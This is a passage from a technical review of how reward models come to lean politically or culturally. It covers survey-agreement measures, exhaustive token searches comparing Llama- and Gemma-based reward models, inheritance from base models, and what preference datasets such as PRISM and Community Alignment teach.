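This is a hypothesis, not one of Elle's findings. Reward models differ greatly in how widely they spread their scores, as Nadaf's figures for Skywork and ArmoRM showed. If a model gives all the options of a survey question nearly equal scores, the softmax gives them nearly equal shares. That flat distribution will be closest to the groups whose answers are most evenly divided, even if the model consistently scores liberal answers higher.

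Suppose a question has four options, ordered from most liberal to most conservative. A reward model scores the most liberal option highest and the other three equally. That option leads by 2 points in a wide-scale version of the model and by 0.2 points in a narrow-scale version. The softmax converts these scores to shares of about (0.71, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.29, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24), respectively. The table compares both sets of shares with three imaginary groups, using the Wasserstein distance. Its last column shows the agreement of a baseline that gives every option a quarter.

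| Group and its answers | Lead of 2 points | Lead of 0.2 points | Uniform answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Divided (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Conservative (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The 0.73, for instance, comes from adding the differences between the cumulative shares (0.41, 0.27 and 0.14), dividing by 3, and subtracting the result from 1. The Jensen-Shannon distance produces the same reversal. On the wide scale, agreement is 0.99 with the liberal group and 0.60 with the divided group, but on the narrow scale it is 0.65 and 0.96.

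Both versions rank the options in the same order and would lean left in a test with matched statements. But the wide-scale version appears to represent liberals, and the narrow-scale version a group whose members disagree with each other.

The lean shows up again when agreement is compared with the uniform baseline. On the narrow scale, agreement is 0.03 above the baseline for the liberal group and 0.03 below it for the other two. On the wide scale, it is 0.29 above for the liberal group and 0.31 below for the others. An auditor could rank the 60 OpinionQA groups by how close their answers are to uniform and check whether the seven models produce much the same ranking. If they do, the ranking mostly reflects how divided each group is. Elle does not report this baseline.

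Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 language models. They averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options, to remove a bias towards whichever option was labelled "A". The base models' answers then became almost uniform. GPT-4's answers were the closest to the human answers, but even they were closer to the census than to uniform answers on only 6 of the 25 questions.

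Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA, models seemed to agree best with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. These were people with low incomes among income groups and moderates among ideological groups. Elle's ranking has the same pattern, with poorer people near the top and the ideological extremes near the bottom. Nearly flat scores would therefore produce two of the clearest results for reward models.

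The hypothesis would also explain why such different models rank the groups so similarly, since all flat distributions are closest to the same groups. But it hasn't been tested for reward models, and the published results don't show how widely each model's scores are spread on survey questions, or whether Southerners and less educated people give unusually divided answers. If Pythia 6.9B's scores were widely spread, its high agreement would need another explanation.

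The scale matters for the trained model too. Under the RLHF formula, a starting model that gives every option equal probability ends up choosing each option with probability proportional to e^(r/β). Elle's softmax is the case where β = 1. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 points has the effect of a lead of 2, which moves the trained model from the table's second column of agreement figures to its first. A reward model that seems to match divided moderates could therefore produce a chatbot that matches united liberals. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* found very one-sided survey answers from one OpenAI model trained with human feedback, which expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden.

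One way to make the scales more comparable is to divide each model's scores by a constant, the temperature, chosen so that its predictions best fit known preferences. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fitted a separate temperature for each scorer on 11,026 preference pairs and tested the results on 11,535 others. But a temperature that suits ordinary requests may not suit political questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the same score can correspond to different probabilities that a response is good on a coding question and on a creative-writing prompt.

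A simpler solution is to ignore the size of the differences. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compare models only by how often one answer scores higher than another, which doesn't change when the scores are multiplied by a positive constant. For a survey, one could count how often the option a model scores highest is also the one a group chooses most often. This loses the strength of each preference, but it would at least show whether the left lean reappears on Pew's questions.

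### Telling a reward model whom to represent

Elle also tested whether describing a group to a model would move its scores towards that group's opinions. The descriptions came in three forms: a short autobiography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a question about the trait with its answer. None helped reliably, and most models matched the groups' opinions better without a description. Elle reports almost no statistically significant effects, but the appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for all three forms, with small effect sizes from 0.064 to 0.148.

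Nearly equal scores might also contribute to this, since a prompt would have to change them a lot before the softmax shares changed much. That could apply to Pythia 6.9B, which had the highest agreement on PRISM and responded little to the descriptions. It fits Beaver less well, because Beaver also responded little but had the lowest agreement.

Results on the EVALUESTEER benchmark are more encouraging. When Ghate and colleagues supplied a full profile of a user's values and preferred style, the best model's accuracy at choosing the answer that suited the user rose from 42% to about 75%. With only the relevant parts of the profile, accuracy exceeded 99%, so the remaining difficulty was picking out the relevant statements from roughly 200 about values. However, the chat models used as judges gained more from information about values than the two trained reward models did. The task was also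 easier than Elle's, because a model only had to pick the better of two answers rather than reproduce a group's whole distribution of opinions.

### Comparisons across countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. For a wider comparison, Ghate and colleagues used ten World Values Survey items that place people on a cultural map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" values (such as quality of life and participation). For each item, they recorded which of the two opposing answers a model chose when given no user profile.

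The models sat towards the secular, self-expression corner of the map. They favoured answers in which God is unimportant and national pride is low, but differed from each other on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. Only 29% of the roughly 94,000 survey respondents fall in that corner, while 41% fall in the opposite one. Because the method counts choices, it avoids the softmax scale problem. It finds a liberal cultural tilt, whereas Elle's method finds agreement with divided groups. This is what the hypothesis predicts, although the two studies share no models and the items barely cover economics.

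A different kind of test measures whether a reward model can recognise what is appropriate in a particular culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark for ten cultures, each with its own language. It covers common knowledge, values, safety and language use, and its questions about values come from the World Values Survey. For each of 8,576 prompts, the model must pick the one suitable answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

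The best system, which used a large general model from the Chinese company Alibaba as a judge, averaged 76.5%. The best conventional reward model, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, reached 73.0%. Values were the hardest of the four areas, and results there varied most between cultures. Performance also depended on language. One 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 77.5% in English and 64.3% in Vietnamese.

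CARB measures a reward model's competence, not its political or ideological lean. A model could score perfectly by giving the traditional answer in one country and the secular answer in another, and a low score doesn't show which way the model errs. Zhang and colleagues also tested what affects the reward scores by editing 300 answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. They either changed the central cultural fact or made a superficial change, such as rephrasing the answer, switching its language or removing the name of the culture. The best models' scores moved most when the fact changed, while weaker models' scores moved more after superficial changes. So a weaker model that seems to share a country's values may only be responding to the language of the answer or the name of the culture.

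Even a close match on every question can still miss how people's opinions correlate. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society, for example, is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested how well four chat models reproduce such correlations in the World Values Survey. With one prompting method, a model from Mistral matched average American answers about as closely as Western countries match each other. But the correlations between its answers were at a distance of 1.62 from the American pattern, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between any two human populations in the study.

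This problem is worse for a reward model, because it gives one fixed set of scores per question, so there is no population of respondents whose answers could correlate. Elle's measure can show that the shares resemble those of, say, Republicans on average, but not that they reflect a combination of views like an individual Republican's.

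## Searching every single-word answer for values

Matched statements and survey questions can only reveal preferences among answers that someone wrote in advance. With one-word answers, researchers can instead score every word or word fragment in a reward model's vocabulary. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten released models and found that the highest-scoring words differed greatly between them. A 2026 follow-up by Christian and colleagues traced some of the differences to the base models and showed that they can persist through extensive preference training. This is good evidence that reward models inherit values, but it is much less clear that those values are political.

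### Scoring the whole vocabulary

Exhaustive token search needs a question that calls for a judgement and allows a very short answer. The main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers had a reward model score each token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to this question. They then ranked all the tokens by score and examined the highest and lowest. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Both vocabularies include emoji, scraps of computer code and fragments of words in many languages.

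The ten models came from the RewardBench leaderboard, and six were built on Llama and four on Gemma. One developer had trained a Llama-based model and a Gemma-based model on the same preference data, yet the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to words for murder and sexual violence, to "Hitler" and to various slurs, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code.

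Both models also gave very low scores to terms for minority groups, "blacks" in one case and "homosexuals" in the other. Christian and colleagues suggest that these groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers of the training data, so the models learned to penalise any mention of them. Another result suggests that the low scores don't reflect hostility. When the team searched for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens in the Gemma-based model, "Jews" appeared in answers to both the question about the greatest thing and the one about the worst thing. A model that had learned hostility to a group should score its name highly as the worst thing.

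The effect is large compared with human judgements. On EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher, "Black people" came about 203rd among more than 7,000 items. The ten reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The site's visitors are not a representative sample, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. The effect also matters for tests with matched statements, because a statement about minority rights could lose points just for naming the group, whatever its position.

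### How much of the difference comes from the base model

To compare whole rankings, the team used Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They then tested whether τ was higher for models that shared a base model or developer, or were close in size or leaderboard position. The base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variance.

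That figure overlaps with the other explanations. When all four factors were included in one regression, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the base model's contribution was only marginal (p < 0.10). The two are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma-based models ranked in the leaderboard's top five, while all six Llama-based models ranked between tenth and twentieth. Those three Gemma models also had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model had more than eight billion.

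The strong result for leaderboard position may be partly an artefact. The regression measures closeness in position as 1 / (1 + difference in rank), which is 1 for a model compared with itself and at most 0.5 for two different models. If the regression included each model's perfect correlation with itself, position would look like an excellent predictor for that reason alone. Ten models are too few to show how much the base model matters, and training runs that vary only the base model give better evidence.

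### Agency, communion and moral words

In their first search, Christian and colleagues used three prompts and judged informally what the top words had in common. For the follow-up, they wrote 54 prompts and analyzed the rankings with word lists from psychology instead. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The 27 in each half combined three adjectives, three endings (such as "ever" and "of all time") and three ways of requesting a single word.

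One set of word lists covers two broad dimensions of human motivation, agency and communion. Agency is about achieving individual goals, with words such as "success", "skills" and "freedom", and communion is about relationships, with words such as "love", "friends" and "family". The other set, the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2, sorts moral words under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The team used only the words for upholding each foundation, not those for violating it. For each model and prompt, they took the median rank of the words on each list, using 263 word rankings for agency and communion and 2,040 for the moral foundations.

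When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The differences were medium-sized (d between 0.40 and 0.43). Using ranks avoids the scale problem that complicates the survey results, but it loses the strength of each preference.

"Llama favours agency" means that Llama-based models favour it more than Gemma-based models do, not that they prefer it to communion. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

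The prompts about the worst thing work as a control. Suppose the gap between the two families on some list of words has two parts: v, a difference in how much they value the words, and g, a difference unrelated to value, such as a general tendency to score rare or formal words lower. Then, roughly,

gap for "best" = v + g,

gap for "worst" = −v + g.

If the gap changes sign between the two kinds of prompt, v must be larger than g in absolute value. If the sign stays the same, g must be larger, and the gap for "best" is weak evidence about values.

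Agency and communion pass this test, since both gaps reversed on the negative prompts. The moral foundations mostly fail. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. On the negative prompts, only the care gap reversed. The authority, loyalty and sanctity gaps kept the same direction, and fairness showed no significant difference. For example, Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did both as the best thing in the world and as the worst.

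Word frequency might be part of g. In the 2025 search, more common words tended to score higher even after the team controlled for how positive or negative the words were. This held for five of the ten models on the "greatest" prompt and eight on the "worst" prompt. If frequency affects one family more than the other, a list with many rare words will show a gap on both kinds of prompt.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

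If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models they were built on should show it too. The team measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each agency and communion noun as an answer to the same prompts. Llama again ranked agency words higher for the best thing, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, and this reversed for the worst thing. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, so the difference predates any training on human preferences.

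A second method turns the formula for RLHF around. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(trained(y | x) / base(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect comparisons between those answers. The equation can be applied even if the second model was not trained from the first. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the trained one, it gives an implicit reward, meaning the scores that would turn Gemma into Llama if RLHF worked perfectly. The researchers could then rank every token by this reward, as they had with real reward models.

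The raw version gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose a scrap of code has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a hundred million under Llama. The logarithm of the ratio is 9.2. If "Freedom" rises from 5% to 50%, the logarithm is only 2.3, although this is a difference that users would notice. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p for the first model and q for the second:

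weighted score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p).

In the example, "Freedom" now gets 0.63 and the scrap of code about 0.00000005. The weighted score can be understood as a measure of how much each token contributes to the visible difference between the two models, but it is no longer the reward in the RLHF formula, so training Gemma on it would not produce Llama.

To check that such a list picks up a real difference in values, the team deliberately created a difference by training a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with ten words from the authority list, including "obedience", "tradition", "hierarchy" and "duty". They then compared this copy with the original on nine held-out prompts. The weighted score ranked those ten words as its top ten, and only the authority list among the moral word lists had a nonzero score. Several of the other measures did worse. This is a useful positive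 control, but an easy one, since the altered model answered every test prompt with one of the ten words. It doesn't show how small a shift the method could detect.

The weighted score, applied to the unaltered models, ranked "Freedom" as the token that most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B. "Love" ranked second to last. A pair of asterisks, the code for bold text, ranked last, so the biggest difference in Gemma's direction was in formatting. The team repeated the comparison for all 21 combinations of three Gemma and seven Llama models, from one billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every one, and the gap generally grew with model size. The 21 results are far from independent because they share models and a single prompt, but they show that the pattern is not a quirk of the first two models.

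### Training on identical data

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the team trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both with the same preference pairs, settings and method. They used two datasets, the Skywork collection of about 77,000 pairs and subsets of Unified Feedback with roughly 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. They ran the token search on copies of each model saved every 1,000 steps.

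On the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the first saved copy and narrowed over the next few as both models changed their scores. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "decision". The ranks settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. Since the data and settings were identical, the base model is the only plausible source of the remaining gap.

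The difference between Llama and Gemma shrank with more data, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs across the subsets for it to mostly disappear. This threshold is less certain than the existence of the gap. The Skywork run stopped closing its gap after about 50,000 pairs, so it isn't obvious why another 50,000 should close it. Larger subsets also meant more training steps, and the published comparison appears to show only one trained model for each combination of base, dataset and amount, so it can't show how much the result would vary between runs.

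The threshold did not hold for a third base model either. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than Gemma-based ones. Their gap did not narrow on the Skywork data, and it remained after more than 100,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

It also persisted in two models, known as GRMs, that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. One was built on Gemma and the other on Llama, and they still differed strikingly on agency and communion. However, their developers had added a term to the loss that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues point out that this term may preserve its values too. We therefore can't tell from the GRMs what 630,000 pairs would do under ordinary training.

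The base model can affect the trained model twice, through the starting odds and through the reward. Suppose a starting model prefers "Freedom" to "Love" by 2 to 1, and a reward model built on the same base scores "Freedom" half a point higher. At β = 1, the trained model will prefer "Freedom" by about 3.3 to 1. If a developer weakens the penalty to free the trained model from its starting point, the reward gets more weight, and it also favors "Freedom".

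### What one-word answers and different vocabularies can hide

People rarely ask chatbots for the best thing in the world, and reward models are trained on whole answers, not single words. The score a model gives "Freedom" may be a poor predictor of how it would score a 300-word answer that defends free markets or free expression. The scores also seem not to depend on whether a single word makes sense as an answer. One model ranked "miraculous" above "miracle", which suggests these scores reflect loose associations with the prompt.

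The team could not score every longer answer, so they adapted a technique from jailbreak research that starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps some of them to raise or lower the score. The highest-scoring strings praised love in broken grammar, often with emoji, and the lowest-scoring were mostly code. Answers that stressed how subjective the question is scored well whether it asked for the best thing or the worst thing. The follow-up presents this as preliminary evidence that the one-word results carry over. But the main searches used a single Gemma-based model, so they cannot show whether the difference between Gemma and Llama holds in longer text.

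A token's rank depends on what else is in the vocabulary, and Gemma's vocabulary is twice as large as Llama's, so ranks from the two families aren't directly comparable. The team compared only words or tokens that both families could score, which excluded many. The analysis of the base models' probabilities, for example, covered only the 82 nouns, out of 162 on the full list, that are single tokens in both vocabularies.

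Some distortion can remain even among shared tokens. The tokens that ranked highest for Llama relative to Gemma included fragments such as "Lib", "Wis", "Cur" and "Har", which look like the beginnings of "Liberty", "Wisdom", "Curiosity" and "Harmony". If Llama splits "Harmony" but Gemma doesn't, Llama's probability for the word goes to "Har", which then appears as a Llama preference even though "Harmony" is a communion word. The main test of the ten reward models is less exposed to this problem because it scored the listed words themselves.

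### Is the inherited difference political?

Moral foundations theory is the most obvious link to politics. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, found in four studies that liberals put care and fairness above the other three foundations, while conservatives gave all five more equal weight. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, confirmed the basic difference in a meta-analysis of 89 samples and data from a large research website. They also found that the difference varied between countries, between Black and White respondents, and depending on whether researchers asked about social or economic politics.

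If one family of reward models were more liberal than the other, it should rank care and fairness words higher, and the other family should rank loyalty, authority and sanctity words higher. The actual results do not divide that way:

| Foundation | More typical of | Higher as the "best thing" in | On "worst thing" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Liberals | Gemma-based models | Reversed, as expected |
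| Fairness | Liberals | Llama-based models | No significant difference |
| Authority | Conservatives | Llama-based models | Same direction |
| Loyalty | Conservatives | Gemma-based models | Same direction |
| Sanctity | Conservatives | Gemma-based models | Same direction |

Each family gets one of the liberal foundations and at least one of the conservative ones, so the difference between families does not follow partisan lines. The table may not support even that conclusion, because the three conservative foundations are exactly the ones that failed to reverse. This leaves care as the only foundation with clear evidence of a difference in values.

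The fairness row is also ambiguous because it combines two ideas of fairness. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) defines its moral categories using a revised questionnaire that splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards in line with merit or contribution). These two can support opposite sides in an argument about taxes or welfare, and a high rank for "fairness" or "justice" does not show which of them a model rewards.

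Word lists are a poor guide to politics, even when the speakers are politicians. In *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites*, Wang and Inbar (2020) analysed 687,360 tweets by members of Congress with a method that compares meanings instead of counting words. Democrats used more language from all five moral foundations than Republicans, including authority and purity. The amount also depended on who was in power, and Democrats used more after they lost the presidency in 2016. Wang and Inbar cite an earlier study by Jeremy Frimer, in which the link between ideology and moral language in political texts changed with the dictionary used. Christian and colleagues took their dictionary from the same study.

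*Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations When Comparing Moral Violations* reports a closer human parallel to a reward model's task of judging which of two texts is better. Blumenau and Lauderdale asked people in Britain and the United States which of two specific wrongs was worse and analysed the choices with a version of the Bradley-Terry model. Strong liberals and strong conservatives weighed some moral foundations differently, in the expected directions, but this explained very little of their judgements, and even people at opposite extremes ranked the wrongs similarly. If people's politics are barely visible in such comparisons, it would be unwise to infer a reward model's politics from its ranking of moral words.

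Preferences for agency and communion also differ by party. Kimmo Eriksson found in three studies with 1,269 participants that Republicans tended to value agentic traits, such as being hardworking and ambitious, while Democrats tended to value communal ones, such as being warm and broadminded (PsyPost, 2018, *Democrats value communal personality traits while Republicans value agentic traits*). *Power Versus Affiliation in Political Ideology* (2015) found a related pattern in chat rooms, news sites and political speeches, where words about affiliation were more common in liberal texts and words about power were more common in conservative texts.

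By that standard, Llama-based reward models look slightly more Republican and Gemma-based ones slightly more Democratic. The results for care support this, but those for fairness, loyalty and sanctity suggest the opposite. The association is also loose, because Eriksson asked about traits that people value in fellow citizens, whereas the clearest difference between the models concerns "freedom" and "love", which Americans of both parties claim to value. None of the 54 prompts mentions a policy, a party or a politician. Exhaustive search would work just as well on a question about the best president or the worst law, and the answers would be much easier to interpret politically.

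Finished chatbots may differ more clearly. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI vary in how they weigh care and fairness against the other three moral foundations. But each company also applied its own preference training, so a difference between Google's and Meta's chatbots may not come from pretraining.

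Inheritance from the base model may still well explain the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found in reward models trained only on facts. All of those models started from Pythia, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the facts from that of the base model. To see whether the lean changes with the base model, researchers could train reward models built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia on the same facts, then score the same political statements with each.

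## What preference data can teach about politics

A reward model can inherit values from its base model, as the comparison of Llama and Gemma showed, or learn them from its preference pairs. The pairs can teach a political preference only if the two answers differ politically and annotators' choices follow that difference. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) call any feature that varies between the two answers a measurable preference, and one that also predicts the choice an expressed preference. In the datasets they analysed, they found clear preferences about how a chatbot should discuss politics, but none that simply favoured the left or the right.

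### Pairs that take the same side

The two-coordinate model from the first section shows why the first condition matters. Let z be the hidden state of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss for a pair is −log σ(w·z), where

w·z = w(politics)·z(politics) + w(style)·z(style).

If both answers in every pair take the same political position, z(politics) is always zero and the loss does not depend on w(politics). The annotators' choices therefore do not change that weight, whatever their politics. In a real reward model the earlier layers change too, so the model's political lean may still drift, but not because of the annotators' political views.

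Pairs that differ politically can also be uninformative. Suppose the left-leaning answer is always 2 units further left and 0.5 units better in style. A weight of 1 on style alone and a weight of 0.25 on politics alone would both give it a lead of 0.5 in every pair, so we cannot tell from the data whether annotators care about style or politics.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the chatbot generates only secular candidate answers, no annotator can express a preference for a faith-based one.

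In a survey, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between answers to ordinary requests that expressed opposite values on the two World Values Survey axes, traditional versus secular and survival versus self-expression. Every country had substantial numbers of people in all four quadrants. But the English answers of 21 chat models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expression quadrant, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' scores. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average.

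The researchers then tested whether models can learn a preference from such answers at all. They took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o label the pairs according to a single value, for example by always choosing the more traditional answer, which made the preference about as one-sided as possible. They trained Llama models on these pairs with several methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, so a 50% win rate means no change.

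DPO reached 49% for traditional values with the eight-billion-parameter Llama model when the candidate answers were sampled independently from one model, and 56% with PRISM's original answers from 21 models. It reached 81% when one model was instructed to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The prompts and the labelling rule were the same each time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from ordinary samples. That is slightly too strong, since DPO reached 63% to 68% for self-expression values with the same model. The study trained chat models, but the result should largely carry over to reward models because DPO's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with an implicit reward.

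### How Community Alignment varies the answers

When a model writes several answers together, including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely, so Zhang and colleagues call the technique negatively correlated sampling. They used it to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. For the first prompt of each conversation, a Llama model wrote three answers together and a fourth in its default style.

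In the team's tests, the instruction raised the share of answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer from 30% to 53%, even though it doesn't mention traditional or secular values, or left and right. The dataset is better suited to studying cultural values than party positions, because the researchers told the model that generated their standard prompts to avoid politics, human rights and misinformation, among other topics. Annotators also wrote their own prompts, however, and were free to bring up politics in them.

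### How much politics the data contain

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified 223,736 documents from the preference data for OLMo 3, a language model with public training data. It found that 1.88% leaned left and 0.42% leaned right, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. The classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in validation tests, so the true ratio may be higher.

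The count does not separate preferred answers from rejected ones, so training on this data may not produce the left lean the count suggests. If both answers in most political pairs lean left, the model learns little from them about left versus right. If most of the left-leaning answers were rejected, training would push the model to the right. More useful figures would be the number of pairs with one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and how often the left-leaning one was preferred.

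Ceron and colleagues also measured stances on eight policy issues and found a correlation of 0.93 between the preference data and the model trained on them. But the base model's stances already had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with its pretraining data, and all the datasets leaned in the same direction on every issue, so the correlation can't show what the preference data added.

Fulay and colleagues found a left lean in fact-trained reward models built on Pythia, which the reward models may have inherited from Pythia's pretraining data. In that dataset, the Pile, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.55 to 1, the most uneven ratio of the four pretraining datasets. This fits the explanation only loosely, because the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model gave many invalid answers, its stances were not significantly correlated with those in the Pile, and it slightly favoured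 restricting migration.

### From answer pairs to named features

To find out what annotators respond to, a researcher could list some features in advance and test each one, but this would miss anything the researcher didn't think of. Movva and colleagues instead let the features come from the data:

1. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text, using a general-purpose OpenAI model. They then subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
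2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair, and the sign of a feature shows which answer has more of it.
3. They show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the answers. They repeat this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions.
4. A second language model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits each description better. The researchers keep the best description if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.
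5. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the annotators' choices from the feature and the difference in length:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·feature + γ·length difference).

Each effect is a change in win rate. An effect of +9% means that, between two answers of equal length, having more of the feature raises an answer's predicted chance of being chosen by nine percentage points.

The features predict choices reasonably well. Their average AUC across five datasets was 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that the team trained on the same data. The features captured 77% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They could therefore be missing a political preference, especially in HH-RLHF.

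### What the annotators favoured

PRISM is the most politically relevant of the datasets because its organisers encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects. These are some of the features that bear on politics:

| Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives substantive information about abortion | +11% | 4% |
| Has a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9% | 10% |
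| Discusses religion neutrally | +9% | 6% |
| Asserts definitive opinions | −8% | 22% |
| Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |

PRISM's annotators wanted the chatbot to engage with controversial subjects in a balanced way, and disliked both blunt opinions and evasion. None of the 23 features that Movva and colleagues describe for PRISM is support for a left-wing or right-wing position. The annotators might still have favored one side if they had to choose between a progressive and a conservative answer, but PRISM may rarely have offered that choice.

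A preference for neutral language could still produce a political reward gap. Some of the right-leaning statements in TwinViews sound more combative than their left-leaning counterparts, and a reward model trained on PRISM might score them lower for that reason alone. The model's political lean would then come from a preference that most people would consider fair.

In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability and eco-friendly options lowered an answer's win rate by 34%. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators are hostile to environmentalism, partly because 75% of them identify as centrist or left-leaning. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because in the current release of the dataset the figure is about right only for annotators who place themselves on a left-right scale, and more than a third do not. Of all the annotators, roughly 27% lean left, 21% are centrists and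 16% lean right.

The examples are better evidence. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to help the environment. Another asked for help building a first website, and the rejected answer began with the website's environmental impact. The annotators probably rejected these answers for being beside the point.

Other results support this reading. Answers also did worse when they emphasised technology or offered spiritual reflections in place of practical details, while direct, practical answers without ethical or systemic critique gained 36%. Each regression controls for length but not for relevance, so the effect of sustainability includes the effect of being off-topic. The instruction to represent diverse values made those values measurable, but it may well have also produced the off-topic answers and so confounded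 values with relevance.

Sustainability is one of five features whose effect differed significantly with the annotators' politics. The published comparison gives only p-values, so it is unclear which side disliked sustainability more. Answers that promoted traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority gained 17%, which could push a reward model to the right on some cultural questions.

Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model might carry the penalty on sustainability over to prompts where the subject is relevant. It could then lean right on climate policy even though the annotators only wanted an answer about clothes. They did not test this, but they used a suitable method in another experiment. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, annotators tended to prefer answers that complied with harmful requests over refusals. The researchers reversed the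 labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. This raised its accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%) without weakening its other abilities. To find out whether the sustainability pairs create a political lean, researchers could reverse or remove them, retrain the model, and compare its scores on matched statements about climate policy before and after.

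It is also unclear how much annotators' choices reflect settled opinions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up a preference on the spot, particularly on questions of value. In two datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic rather than random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A small political preference in such data could come from which annotators the developer kept.

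### Principal components of preferences

Principal component analysis (PCA) is another way to find axes without naming them in advance. It looks for the directions along which data vary most. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, apply it to z, the hidden state of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. If Σ is the covariance matrix of these differences, the components are the directions w that satisfy

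Σw = λw,

where λ is the variance along w. Each component can act as the weights of a separate reward model. A model with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state has 4,096 components, and any set of weights is a combination of them.

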